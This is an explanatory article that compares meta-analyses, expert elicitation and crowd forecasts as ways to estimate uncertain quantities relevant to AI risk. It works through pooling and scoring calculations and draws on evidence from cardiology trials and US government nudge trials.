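# Literature syntheses and crowd forecasts as sources for AI risk quantities: when to rely on which

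## Three ways to estimate an unknown quantity, and how calibration is measured

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on quantities that nobody can look up, such as how fast a model's performance grows with computing power, when a given capability will arrive, and how much an AI system helps someone who wants to do harm. People estimate such quantities in three main ways. They pool the results of published studies, question a few selected experts under a fixed procedure, or combine many people's forecasts into one. All three methods are older than these questions about AI, and people in medicine, psychology and government have tried them on problems whose answers later became known.

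Literature synthesis pools published studies by a formal, documented procedure. In a systematic review, the reviewers search for and select studies by rules they set in advance, so that they cannot simply pick the ones they like. A meta-analysis may follow, which computes a weighted average of the studies' results and an interval around it. The pooled estimate leaves out anything that was never measured or never published.

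In structured expert elicitation, an organiser chooses a small number of specialists, asks each for a best guess and a range or full probability distribution, and combines the answers by a rule stated beforehand. Some of these rules give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. The result is a distribution that can reflect things the experts know but have never written down.

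A crowd forecast also comes from people's judgment, but from many more people, whose answers are usually combined by a simple rule such as a median, another average or a market price. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) review research on combining judgments and describe the choice between a crowd and an expert panel as a trade-off between expertise and number of people. They found no agreed best way to combine the answers, and so little communication between fields that a plain average has at least three names.

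### A meta-analysis worked by hand

Suppose three trials each measured how many points a piece of software adds to people's test scores. Trial A found 2 points, trial B found 4 and trial C found 9. Their standard errors, which give the typical size of the chance error in each result, are 1, 1 and 2, so trial C is the least precise.

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical treatments, describe two stages. The analyst first puts every study's result into the same form, which the example has already done, and then takes a weighted average. In the most common version the weight is one divided by the square of the standard error. That gives A and B a weight of 1 each and C a weight of 0.25, so the mean is

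(1 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 0.25 × 9) / 2.25 = 3.7.

The standard error of this mean is one divided by the square root of the summed weights, or 0.67. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 2.4 to 5.0.

This is the fixed-effect result, and its interval depends on the strong assumption that all three trials measured exactly the same quantity and differ only by chance. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) accept this assumption for cases like flawless measurements of one physical constant, but they think it seldom holds in medicine and social science. Real differences between the quantities that studies measured are called heterogeneity.

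The trials themselves carry some evidence on this. Take each trial's distance from the pooled mean, square it, multiply by the trial's weight and add up. The total, Q, is 2.78 + 0.11 + 7.11 = 10. If chance were the only source of disagreement, Q would average the number of studies minus one, which is 2. The excess of 8 converts into a between-study variance, written τ² (tau squared), through a formula of DerSimonian and Laird. With w for the weights and k for the number of studies,

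τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 8 / (2.25 − 0.92) = 6.

So the true effects seem to vary across settings with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, the square root of 6. Another common measure, I², is the share of the disagreement that chance does not explain, which here is 8/10, or 80%.

A random-effects meta-analysis includes this variance in the weights. Each study's weight is now one divided by the sum of its squared standard error and τ², which is 1/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 1/10 for C. Trial C's share of the total weight rises from 11% to 26%, because when the settings differ, a precise study of one setting gives less information about the average setting. The mean becomes 4.6 and its standard error becomes 1.6.

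The interval around 4.6 still describes only the average of the true effects. Someone who wants to know what will happen in the next setting needs the prediction interval, which adds the spread of the effects to the uncertainty about their mean:

4.6 ± 1.96 × √(τ² + 1.6²) = 4.6 ± 5.7, or about −1.2 to 10.3.

| Interval (95%) | Centre | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect confidence interval | 3.7 | 2.4 to 5.0 | one effect shared by all settings |
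| Random-effects confidence interval | 4.6 | 1.4 to 7.7 | the average effect across settings |
| Prediction interval, normal approximation | 4.6 | −1.2 to 10.3 | the true effect in a new, similar setting |

A reader who saw only the fixed-effect interval would believe that the software adds between two and five points in every setting. Under the random-effects model, the true effect in a new setting has only about a one in three chance of falling in that range, and about a 6% chance of being below zero. The reader would probably also dismiss trial C as a fluke, though the software may work unusually well in that trial's setting.

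The mistake is common. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* reports that, of 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model, 26 had potentially moderate or large heterogeneity. Switching to a random-effects model but reporting only the mean is not much better. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein given to critically ill patients, with 80 invented trials. The real trials agreed with one another and the invented results varied widely, but the invented set was constructed so that both had the same random-effects mean and standard error. A doctor should treat the two bodies of evidence very differently, but the usual summary line would not distinguish them.

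The prediction interval is also very unreliable with three studies, partly because τ² = 6 is itself a rough estimate. To allow for that, Deeks and colleagues replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For three studies the multiplier is 4.3 and the interval becomes −8.1 to 17.2. Higgins and colleagues originally proposed k − 2 degrees of freedom, which here would give −33 to 42, too wide to be useful. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, see no convincing theoretical basis for the k − 2 version. They also note that software packages differ in their defaults, so two analysts with the same data can publish quite different intervals. The handbook chapter encourages prediction intervals only with a reasonable number of studies, for example five or more.

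Mátrai and colleagues also found in simulations that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. When studies are few, most intervals cover nearly all of the true effects and the rest cover far too few, and readers cannot tell from a published interval which kind it is. The interval is also too narrow for predicting a later trial's reported result, because it is for the true effect in the new setting and the reported result includes chance error as well. For a new trial with a standard error of 1, the range for the reported result would be about −1.5 to 10.6.

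None of these intervals corrects for publication bias, which arises when striking results are more likely to be published. This bias tends to affect small studies most, and the random-effects method gives small studies more weight. If trial C was published only because its result of 9 was striking, the move from 3.7 to 4.6 was in the wrong direction.

### From many forecasts to one

Suppose three people forecast the chance of some event at 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 10% and the mean is 17%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the forecasts become 1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 2 to 3. The cube root of their product is about 0.115, which is a probability of about 10%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on the theory of forecasting, calls this logarithmic pooling, since it averages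 the logarithms of the odds.

The median and the geometric mean of odds agree here by coincidence. If the lowest forecast were 0.02% instead of 2%, the median would stay the same, the mean would fall from 17.3% to 16.7%, and the geometric mean of odds would fall to 2.4%. That last drop is appropriate if the low forecaster knows something the others do not, but badly misleading if they misplaced the decimal point.

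The correct rule for combining forecasts depends on how they relate to each other. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the rule for two sources in several cases. If each number holds under a different assumption, and only one of the assumptions is true, the right rule is to average the probabilities, weighted by how likely each assumption is. If the forecasters all looked at the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds is right. If they started from the same prior probability and then each saw independent evidence, the odds should be multiplied, with a correction so that the shared prior counts only once. For forecasts of 2%, 10% and 40%, independent evidence and a shared prior of 50% would give a combined probability of about 0.15%, compared with about 10% from the geometric mean of odds and 17% from the plain average. Real crowds have partly shared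 and partly independent evidence, and nobody knows the exact mix.

That is one reason for extremizing, which means multiplying the averaged log-odds by a factor above one to push the pooled forecast away from 50%. Extremizing improved scores in the forecasting tournaments that Tammet and colleagues cite. It can also change a forecast substantially. A factor of 1.5 would turn the 10% in the example into less than 4%.

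The method used to combine forecasts often matters less for ordinary questions than for rare catastrophes, where forecasts of the same event can differ by factors of ten or a hundred. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compared several ways to combine ten machine forecasts of the same question. The mean, the median and a trimmed mean all scored about 0.114 on an error scale, against 0.118 for a single forecast picked at random. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in groups of thirty human forecasters, probably because a few extreme forecasts distort the mean.

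Crowd forecasts come from prediction markets or prediction polls. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 30%. In a prediction poll, each person states a probability, a formula combines the answers, and everyone gets an accuracy score once the outcome is known. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, is a prediction poll whose community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, with recent ones weighted more heavily. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared markets and polls in the last season of a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and found that the two systems tied. The choice of forecasters mattered more, as small crowds drawn from the top 2% of earlier forecasters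 beat crowds about three times their size.

Those top forecasters are called superforecasters, and a popular claim about them overstates the evidence. It holds that they beat intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by 30%. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review on an online forum, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022) went back to the underlying study. The winning entry was an algorithm that weighted and extremized forecasts from a much wider pool, and a market of ordinary forecasters did about as well as a market of analysts. They found surprisingly few studies that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the one that did showed an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters.

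### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

A single event cannot show whether a probability other than 0 or 1 was right, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated uncertainty matches what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. For ranges, calibration is measured by interval coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. A person whose 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time is overconfident.

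A short record is weak evidence about coverage. A perfectly calibrated person who gives twenty 90% intervals still has about a 13% chance of missing four or more, so 16 hits out of 20 is not enough to conclude that someone is overconfident. Twelve hits out of 20 is much stronger evidence, because a calibrated person would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries.

Forecasts can also be calibrated without being informative. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Forecasts also need sharpness, which is how concentrated they are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster knows the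 current state of the weather and another knows only its long-run distribution. Both give 90% intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the informed forecaster's intervals are 3.3 units wide and the uninformed one's are 4.7. Two other forecasters, whose every forecast has a built-in error, also passed the standard graphical check for calibration or came so close that the eye could not tell.

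The Brier score measures both properties together. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Some tournaments, including the one that Atanasov and colleagues studied, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

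Anna and Ben forecast the same ten questions, seven of which resolve "yes". Anna gives 70% to all of them, so her Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Ben gives 90% to five questions, all of which resolve "yes", and 40% to the other five, two of which do. His score is (5 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.125. Anna is perfectly calibrated and Ben is slightly off, because the events he put at 90% happened every time, but Ben is clearly the more useful forecaster.

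MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the formula that separates these effects. A Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability:

- Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of "yes". For Anna and Ben alike it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- Resolution measures how far the forecaster's groups of questions differ from that overall frequency. Anna has one group and scores 0. Ben's two groups came out at 100% and 40%, which earns him 0.09.
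- Reliability, despite the name, is a penalty for miscalibration. It is 0 for Anna and 0.005 for Ben.

Ben's total is 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.125, as before. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so MacKay warns against comparing scores from different tournaments. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores 0.25 when the event happens half the time and 0.09 when it happens one time in ten.

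The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, and 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%. MacKay also points out that, under scores of this type, the average forecast does better than the forecasters do on average. Take the forecasts of 2%, 10% and 40%. If the event does not happen, the three people score 0.057 on average and their mean forecast scores 0.030. If it does happen, the figures are 0.710 and 0.683. This advantage follows from arithmetic, however well or poorly informed the forecasters are, and it does not imply that the average beats the best forecaster.

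The Brier score barely distinguishes between different small probabilities. Suppose one person puts a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, nearly the same, although the second person thought it a hundred times less likely. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, separates them more clearly, at −4.6 and −9.2. It is minus infinity for anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens.

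### Parameters, trends and one-off events

How useful each method is depends on the kind of quantity being estimated. A parameter already has a value, even if nobody knows it. Examples are a drug's effect in a given group of patients, the scaling exponent in a law that relates a model's error to its computing power, and the uplift from a particular AI model, meaning how much better people perform a task with the model than a comparison group does without it. Researchers can measure parameters, so a literature can contain direct evidence about them, which meta-analysis is designed to combine. However, the studies may not have measured the same parameter. Uplift from one model is a different quantity from uplift from its successor, and an average of the two may not describe any system that people use.

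When a trend extends into the future, published studies can measure only its past. For instance, they can record the time horizons of successive AI systems, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that each system completes at a stated success rate. Pooling the studies can tighten the estimate of past growth. Suppose they put the doubling time of some quantity at six months, give or take one month. If that pace holds for two years, the quantity will grow roughly 11-fold to 28-fold. If it slows to one doubling a year, growth will be 4-fold, far below that range. A confidence interval around the past slope leaves out the uncertainty about whether the pace will hold.

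Studies can't directly measure the probability or date of a one-off event such as the first arrival of human-level AI, because there is no sample of past cases. The relevant papers contain frequencies of loosely similar events, models with debatable inputs, and forecasts. Combining those forecasts with meta-analysis formulas can produce an estimate that looks more precise than it is. Suppose four papers each give a date with a standard error of five years, and all four extrapolate from the same data. The fixed-effect formula treats them as independent and returns a standard error of two and a half years, although the last three papers add no new data. Published forecasts are judgments, so it matters how much evidence they share, just as it does for a crowd's forecasts.

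McAndrew and colleagues report a similar division in the forecasting literature. Statistical models typically beat human intuition when data are plentiful and well structured, while people can draw on loosely similar experience when data are sparse or missing. Judgment is therefore hard to avoid when forecasting a one-off event, even if it is weak.

The kind of quantity also determines how the estimate can be checked afterwards. Questions about events resolve, so a forecaster who answers many short-range ones builds up a record. A forecast for the 2040s can't be scored for a long time, so trust in it has to rest on the forecaster's record on nearer questions, which may not carry over. A parameter never resolves, so the best available check on a meta-analysis is usually a later and much larger study. That study's result should be compared with the meta-analysis's prediction interval, widened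 to allow for the new study's own chance error.

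## Medical treatments: meta-analyses, expert opinion and later large trials

Medicine has an unusually long record of syntheses tested by later evidence, because a large trial sometimes follows a meta-analysis of small ones on the same question. In one of the best-known studies, *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) compared meta-analyses with expert advice on treating heart attacks. They collected the randomised trials of heart-attack treatments, along with thirty years of textbook chapters and review articles. They recalculated the pooled result each time a new trial appeared, a method called cumulative meta-analysis, and checked what experts were recommending at the time.

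Experts were often many years behind the trial evidence. The standard example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, pooled 33 trials of the drug from 1959 to 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds of death were about 26% lower with the drug (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). The next 25 trials added 34,542 patients and hardly changed the estimate. Yet it took until about 1986, 13 years after the trials could have shown a benefit, for more than half of the experts to recommend clot-dissolving drugs even for specific groups of patients.

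The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, a commentary by Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers, quotes more of these findings. Most experts did not recommend drugs that stop blood platelets from clumping until 1986, ten years after cumulative meta-analysis could have shown that they worked. Some experts kept recommending treatments that did not improve survival or might have been harmful. Neither Rennie nor Chalmers was a neutral observer, since Rennie had handled the 1992 paper as a journal editor and Chalmers had cited it to a parliamentary committee.

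These delays partly reflect hindsight, because nobody had run the 1973 calculation in 1973. Overviews of the streptokinase trials came out in 1982 and 1985, and the delay is about four years if counted from the first. For the platelet drugs, counting from the first published meta-analysis shortens the delay from ten years to six. The textbook authors were also giving informal opinions. Nobody asked them for a probability or combined their answers by a rule, so the study provides little evidence about how a structured panel or a crowd forecast would have done.

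### When was the streptokinase evidence conclusive?

The 1973 date is also disputed, because repeatedly testing data as they accumulate makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing, ten evenly spaced tests at the usual 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, reanalysed the trials with a method that requires stronger results while the data are few, and found that the evidence became conclusive only in 1985. By then the two largest trials, GISSI (Italian, 11,712 patients) and ISIS-2 (international, 17,187 patients), had already begun.

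Boesen and Gluud also doubt that anyone should have pooled the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug that acts on clotting, and others with a placebo or no treatment. Some counted deaths at three weeks and others at six months. When they kept only the trials with a placebo or untreated comparison group, the result reached borderline significance only once GISSI was complete. Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that developed the method and did not register their analysis in advance, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

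The size of the effect is less controversial, and the pooled small trials, whatever their flaws, came very close to it. The 1982 overview estimated that streptokinase cut the risk of death by 20%, and the 1985 overview estimated an odds ratio of 0.76. GISSI later found a 19% reduction in risk, with an interval from 10% to 28%, and ISIS-2 found 25% lower odds of death from vascular causes within five weeks.

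The same approach failed with magnesium. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) describes how seven small trials had found a highly significant fall in deaths after heart attacks by 1990. An updated meta-analysis in 1993 led to the argument that doctors should adopt this "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" treatment without further delay. Then ISIS-4, a very large trial, found no benefit. Doctors who ignored the meta-analysis and waited were right about magnesium, but the same habit had delayed their use of streptokinase.

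### Forty outcomes from later large trials

Two famous drugs are too few to show how often meta-analyses mislead. LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues (1997) looked for cases systematically in *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*. They took every trial published in four leading medical journals from 1991 to 1994 that had at least 1,000 patients and was large enough to detect the benefit its designers were looking for. Then they searched for earlier meta-analyses of the same treatment, with similar patients and at least one outcome in common. They found 12 trials, 19 meta-analyses and 40 outcomes.

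They called a result positive if it showed a statistically significant benefit and negative otherwise, and treated the large trial as the truth. By this standard, 6 of the 19 positive meta-analysis results (32%) would have led doctors to adopt an ineffective treatment, and 7 of the 21 negative ones (33%) would have led them to reject a useful one. In one case, a clearly positive meta-analysis with 394 patients supported low-dose aspirin to prevent poor growth of the fetus, but a later trial with 9,364 patients found no benefit.

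LeLorier and colleagues could reanalyze four of the unconfirmed positive results with a random-effects model, and all four stayed significant. The use of a fixed-effect model therefore does not explain the errors in those four cases.

Much of the high error rate comes from how agreement is defined, however. Suppose a meta-analysis finds an odds ratio of 0.80 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.03, and a large trial then finds 0.80 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.91. The estimates are identical, but only the trial's is significant, so the meta-analysis counts as a false negative. LeLorier and colleagues acknowledged that their measure overstates the statistical disagreement. The trial and meta-analysis estimates differed significantly for only 5 of the 40 outcomes, and they never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

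Other researchers who used this less strict test reported better agreement. *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* (1996) found that large and small trials agreed in 82% to 90% of meta-analyses under random-effects calculations. Fixed-effect calculations produced twice as many disagreements. Furukawa, Streiner and Hori's *Discrepancies among megatrials* (2000) questioned the use of large trials as the standard by comparing them with one another. Pairs of large trials on the same question had compatible results only 73% of the time.

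| Study | Comparison | Meaning of "agree" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeLorier and colleagues | 40 outcomes, meta-analysis and later large trial | same verdict on significance | 27 of 40 |
| LeLorier and colleagues | the same 40 outcomes | no significant difference | 35 of 40 |
| *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* | 79 meta-analyses, chosen by trial size | no disagreement under random effects | 90% |
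| *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* | 61 meta-analyses, chosen by statistical power | no disagreement under random effects | 82% |
| Furukawa and colleagues | 289 pairs of large trials | no significant difference | 73% |

The 73% is not proof that large trials are less reliable than meta-analyses. Large trials have narrow intervals, so a given difference between two of them is easier to detect, whereas a meta-analysis with a wide interval is compatible with almost any result. A fairer comparison uses kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. On whether results were significant, kappa was 0.35 between meta-analyses and large trials, and 0.33 among the large trials that Furukawa and colleagues took from the 1997 study. By that measure, a meta-analysis predicted a large trial's result about as well as another large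 trial did.

*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024), a newer and much bigger comparison, supports this. It compared 82 trials of more than 10,000 people each with smaller trials on the same questions and found broadly similar results overall. But the smaller trials that came out before the very large ones showed more favourable effects than both the very large trials and the small trials that came later. Anyone who uses a synthesis as a forecast has only the earlier trials, so the pooled benefit is probably too high, even if it points in the right direction.

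### Do prediction intervals hold the next result?

Prediction intervals concern the next trial, so they need their own test. Much of the testing, including that by Mátrai and colleagues, uses simulated data. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025), the original formula of Higgins and colleagues performed relatively poorly when effects differed between settings. Newer methods came close to the nominal 95% coverage, and all of them improved as the number of studies grew. However, simulations draw the next study from the same distribution as the earlier ones and don't include the suppression of disappointing results.

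Evidence from real trials is more limited. *Early Optimistic Effect in Periodontology and Implant Dentistry Trials* compared dental meta-analyses with the first trial on each question. The prediction interval contained the first trial's estimate in 92% of cases, while the confidence interval around the average contained it in only 52%. However, this tests the meta-analyses against earlier trials, not later ones. The first trial's effect was larger than the pooled effect in 70% of cases, so a forecaster who started from the first trial would usually have expected too large an effect.

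An interval may also contain the later result only because it is too wide to be much use. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* pooled small early trials of clot-dissolving drugs given as a quick injection, to see what they implied for the larger trials that followed. For bleeding inside the skull, the 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.05 to 3.79, which is anything from a 95% reduction in the odds to almost four times the odds. The same analysis gave an 82% probability that the injection would do better than the comparison treatment in a new trial, which sounds much more informative than the interval.

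### Forecasts by the people who run the trials

Trial leaders know the details of their own trial and have usually read the earlier literature, which might help them forecast the trial's outcomes. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports a test, begun in 2013, in which researchers asked the leaders of newly planned trials how likely their trial was to achieve its main result, recruit enough patients and close on time. The researchers stopped collecting data in June 2019, once main results were available for 100 trials.

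The leaders were consistently too optimistic about both the science and the logistics, as good outcomes happened less often than their probabilities implied. Trials with positive results may report sooner. If so, the first 100 results contain too many successes, and the leaders were even more overoptimistic about the science than they appear.

Trial leaders are not disinterested forecasters, because they have spent years preparing their trials and need funders and patients to believe in them. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well independent doctors or a crowd of trained forecasters would predict results. It also compared the leaders' forecasts with outcomes, not with a synthesis of earlier trials. A published synthesis can at least anchor such judgments. The GISSI investigators planned for a 20% reduction in deaths, the same figure as in the 1982 overview, and found 19%.

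### How quickly reviews age

Even a good synthesis covers only the evidence available at its last search. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* found a median of 25.6 months between the published plan for a review of treatments and the finished review. The search falls within that period, so a review is already partly out of date when it appears. Of 8,141 such reviews, 63.3% had never been updated.

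*Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* reports a median time to update of 35.4 months for 204 reviews that pooled results on their main outcome. Reviewers may have updated earlier or later than the evidence required. Of the 171 reviews whose trials the researchers could date, 60 had new trials to add, and 15 of those had new trials within a year of publication. Reviewers updated those 15 sooner, after a median of 25.3 months, but this still typically left doctors with an incomplete review for a year or more.

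Old reviews are often still correct. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a study of reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, cites earlier findings that only 3% to 9% of updates changed the results and conclusions. Updating every review on a fixed schedule therefore wastes effort, and it takes less work to look first for signs that a review is out of date. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013) tried this on 24 reviews for a US health agency in *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*.

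Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Living Systematic Reviews*, proposed online reviews that researchers revise as new evidence appears, for questions where new studies arrive quickly. The idea spread during the covid-19 pandemic, and Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 living reviews on the disease by November 2022. A typical plan sets a schedule for updates and lists events that prompt extra ones. For example, *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* plans a new search every six months and an extra update after a major trial or a regulator's approval.

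Living systematic reviews are hard to keep up to date. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, managed monthly searches and three full updates in two years, but report that many living reviews never publish more than one update. Software can do part of the work. *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending* describes tools that detect new papers, select the relevant ones and extract their data. But even a fully up-to-date review can't include a trial's results before they are reported. ISIS-2, for example, enrolled patients from 1985 to 1987 and reported in 1988.

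### Why pooling worked as well as it did

Conditions in medicine were favourable for meta-analysis. Random assignment meant that treated and untreated patients differed only by chance at the start, so each trial estimated the effect of the drug itself, although the early streptokinase trials did this imperfectly. Doses and accompanying care changed between 1959 and 1988, but the drug remained the same, so a trial from the 1960s could still provide evidence about patients in the 1980s. An AI system tested this year, by contrast, may no longer be in use when the paper comes out.

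The trials also shared death as an outcome, which is hard to misjudge because it needs no rating scale. Kastrati and colleagues chose death from any cause as their second outcome because it is the most severe and objective. Even so, Boesen and Gluud complained about differences in follow-up, which can change what "deaths" means.

Listing trials in a public registry before their results are known helps reviewers find the ones that were never published. Kastrati and colleagues could see from a registry that 2 of 91 eligible very large trials had no published results. Publication bias is hard to measure without such a list, which is why a complete set of 126 government trials is so valuable in research on nudges. Limiting an analysis to registered trials can also change its conclusion. Boesen and Gluud cite an analysis of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces surgical bleeding, in which all 128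 trials together gave conclusive evidence of benefit, but the two with advance registration and a main outcome fixed beforehand were far from conclusive on their own. Two trials may be too few to settle the question, so a reviewer has to choose between many weaker trials and a few stronger ones.

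## Nudges: published studies, forecasters and 126 government trials

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves people's options and costs almost unchanged. Two US government teams documented every nudge trial they ran. Reviewers of medical trials usually lack such a complete record.

For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) worked with the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which serves federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which mostly served cities. The two units ran 165 trials from 2015 to July 2019. DellaVigna and Linos kept the 126 that assigned people at random, had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated. They left out trials that changed the default, meaning what happens to people who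 do nothing. The 126 trials tested 243 nudges on 23.5 million people. In one, some service members got the usual email about re-enrolling in a savings plan and others got a simpler, personalised one with clear steps. Only 16 of the 126 have become academic papers.

For the published literature, they applied the same rules to 102 studies from two earlier meta-analyses, which left 26 papers with 74 nudges and about 505,000 people. They also asked 237 people to forecast the results. The table gives the average increase in the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged.

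| Estimate | Percentage points | Distance from the government result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 journal papers, plain average | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Journal papers, corrected for selective publication | 3.2 (standard error 1.9) | 1.8 |
| Median forecaster | 4 | 2.6 |
| Median forecaster who worked in a nudge unit | 1.95 | 0.6 |
| 126 government trials | 1.4 (standard error 0.3) | |

The uncorrected literature was by far the least accurate. The corrected figure was more accurate than the general crowd, but DellaVigna and Linos built the correction when they already had the government results, so it was not a forecast.

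The 8.7 also depends on how one pools the papers. In the *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos tried several standard methods without correction. The DerSimonian–Laird random-effects method gave 5.4 and the fixed-effect method gave 2.4. The fixed-effect method assumes that every trial has the same true effect, which is clearly false here. It still came closer to the government result than the corrected estimate did, probably because it gives very little weight to small trials.

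### How the correction works

Selective publication, or publication bias, covers both papers that journals reject and studies that researchers never write up. DellaVigna and Linos estimated its strength from the published papers themselves.

They took the highest t-statistic (an effect divided by its standard error) in each paper, because many trials test several nudges at once and one significant result seems to be enough to get a paper published. A t-statistic above 1.96 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. People's behaviour doesn't change at that threshold, so if every trial were published, roughly as many papers should fall just below it as just above. Nine papers fell between 1.96 and 2.96, and two between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials had no such jump.

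The ratio of two to nine suggests that a trial with no significant result had about 22% of a significant trial's chance of publication. To use all the papers, not only the eleven near the line, DellaVigna and Linos fitted a model that starts with a distribution of true effects, adds each trial's chance error, and then discards some share of the trials with no significant result. With the distribution and share that best explained the published results, a trial with no significant result had 10% of a significant trial's chance of publication. The corrected estimate is the average of that distribution before any discarding, 3.2 points.

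A hypothetical example shows why the average falls so much. Suppose 100 trials each test a nudge that truly adds 3 points, with a standard error of 3, which is about average for the journal papers. About 17 of them will be statistically significant because chance raised their estimates, which average 7.5 points. The other 83 average about 2.1. If journals publish all 17 and a tenth of the rest, the published average is almost 6, nearly twice the true effect. An analyst who knows that only a tenth of the insignificant trials were published can count each published one ten times, which brings the average back to about 3. If the standard error were 0.3, as in a typical government trial, practically all 100 trials would be significant and the published average would be right without correction.

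The corrected estimate of 3.2 has a standard error of 1.9, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 7, which includes both the government result and the median forecast. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. DellaVigna and Linos used a mixture of two normal distributions because a few journal nudges had very large effects. A single normal distribution fits badly and gives 5.2.

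The 16 government trials that became papers allow a small direct check of the selection model, because the results of all the trials are known. The average effect in those 16 was 0.97 points, compared with 1.4 for all the trials. The model estimated that selection was about as strong as in the journals and lowered the estimate to 0.36, further from the full average. Sixteen trials are too few to reject the method, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, but a correction can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

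### Were they the same kind of nudge?

The government trials are a good record of what those two units achieved, but a weaker test of the journal papers, because the nudges differed. About 28% of the journal nudges involved in-person contact, compared with less than 1% of the government ones, which mostly used emails, letters and postcards. The journal papers also had many more nudges about the environment, which had an average effect of 23 points. Government staff also reported having to compromise more on their designs.

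These differences are hard to separate from selective publication, because nudges delivered in person tend to have small samples. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos found that controlling for the trials' statistical power removed the whole gap between the two sets, and controlling for the type of nudge removed about two thirds, so the two explanations overlap. They concluded that publication bias could account for the full gap. In the 2022 *Econometrica* version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to the type of nudge.

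In one model in the supplement, the journal nudges average about 3 points after correction, but they would average about 1.5 if they had the same mix of topics and methods as the government nudges. The corrected estimate of 3.2 may therefore be roughly right for the kind of nudge that academics test but too high for a government letter.

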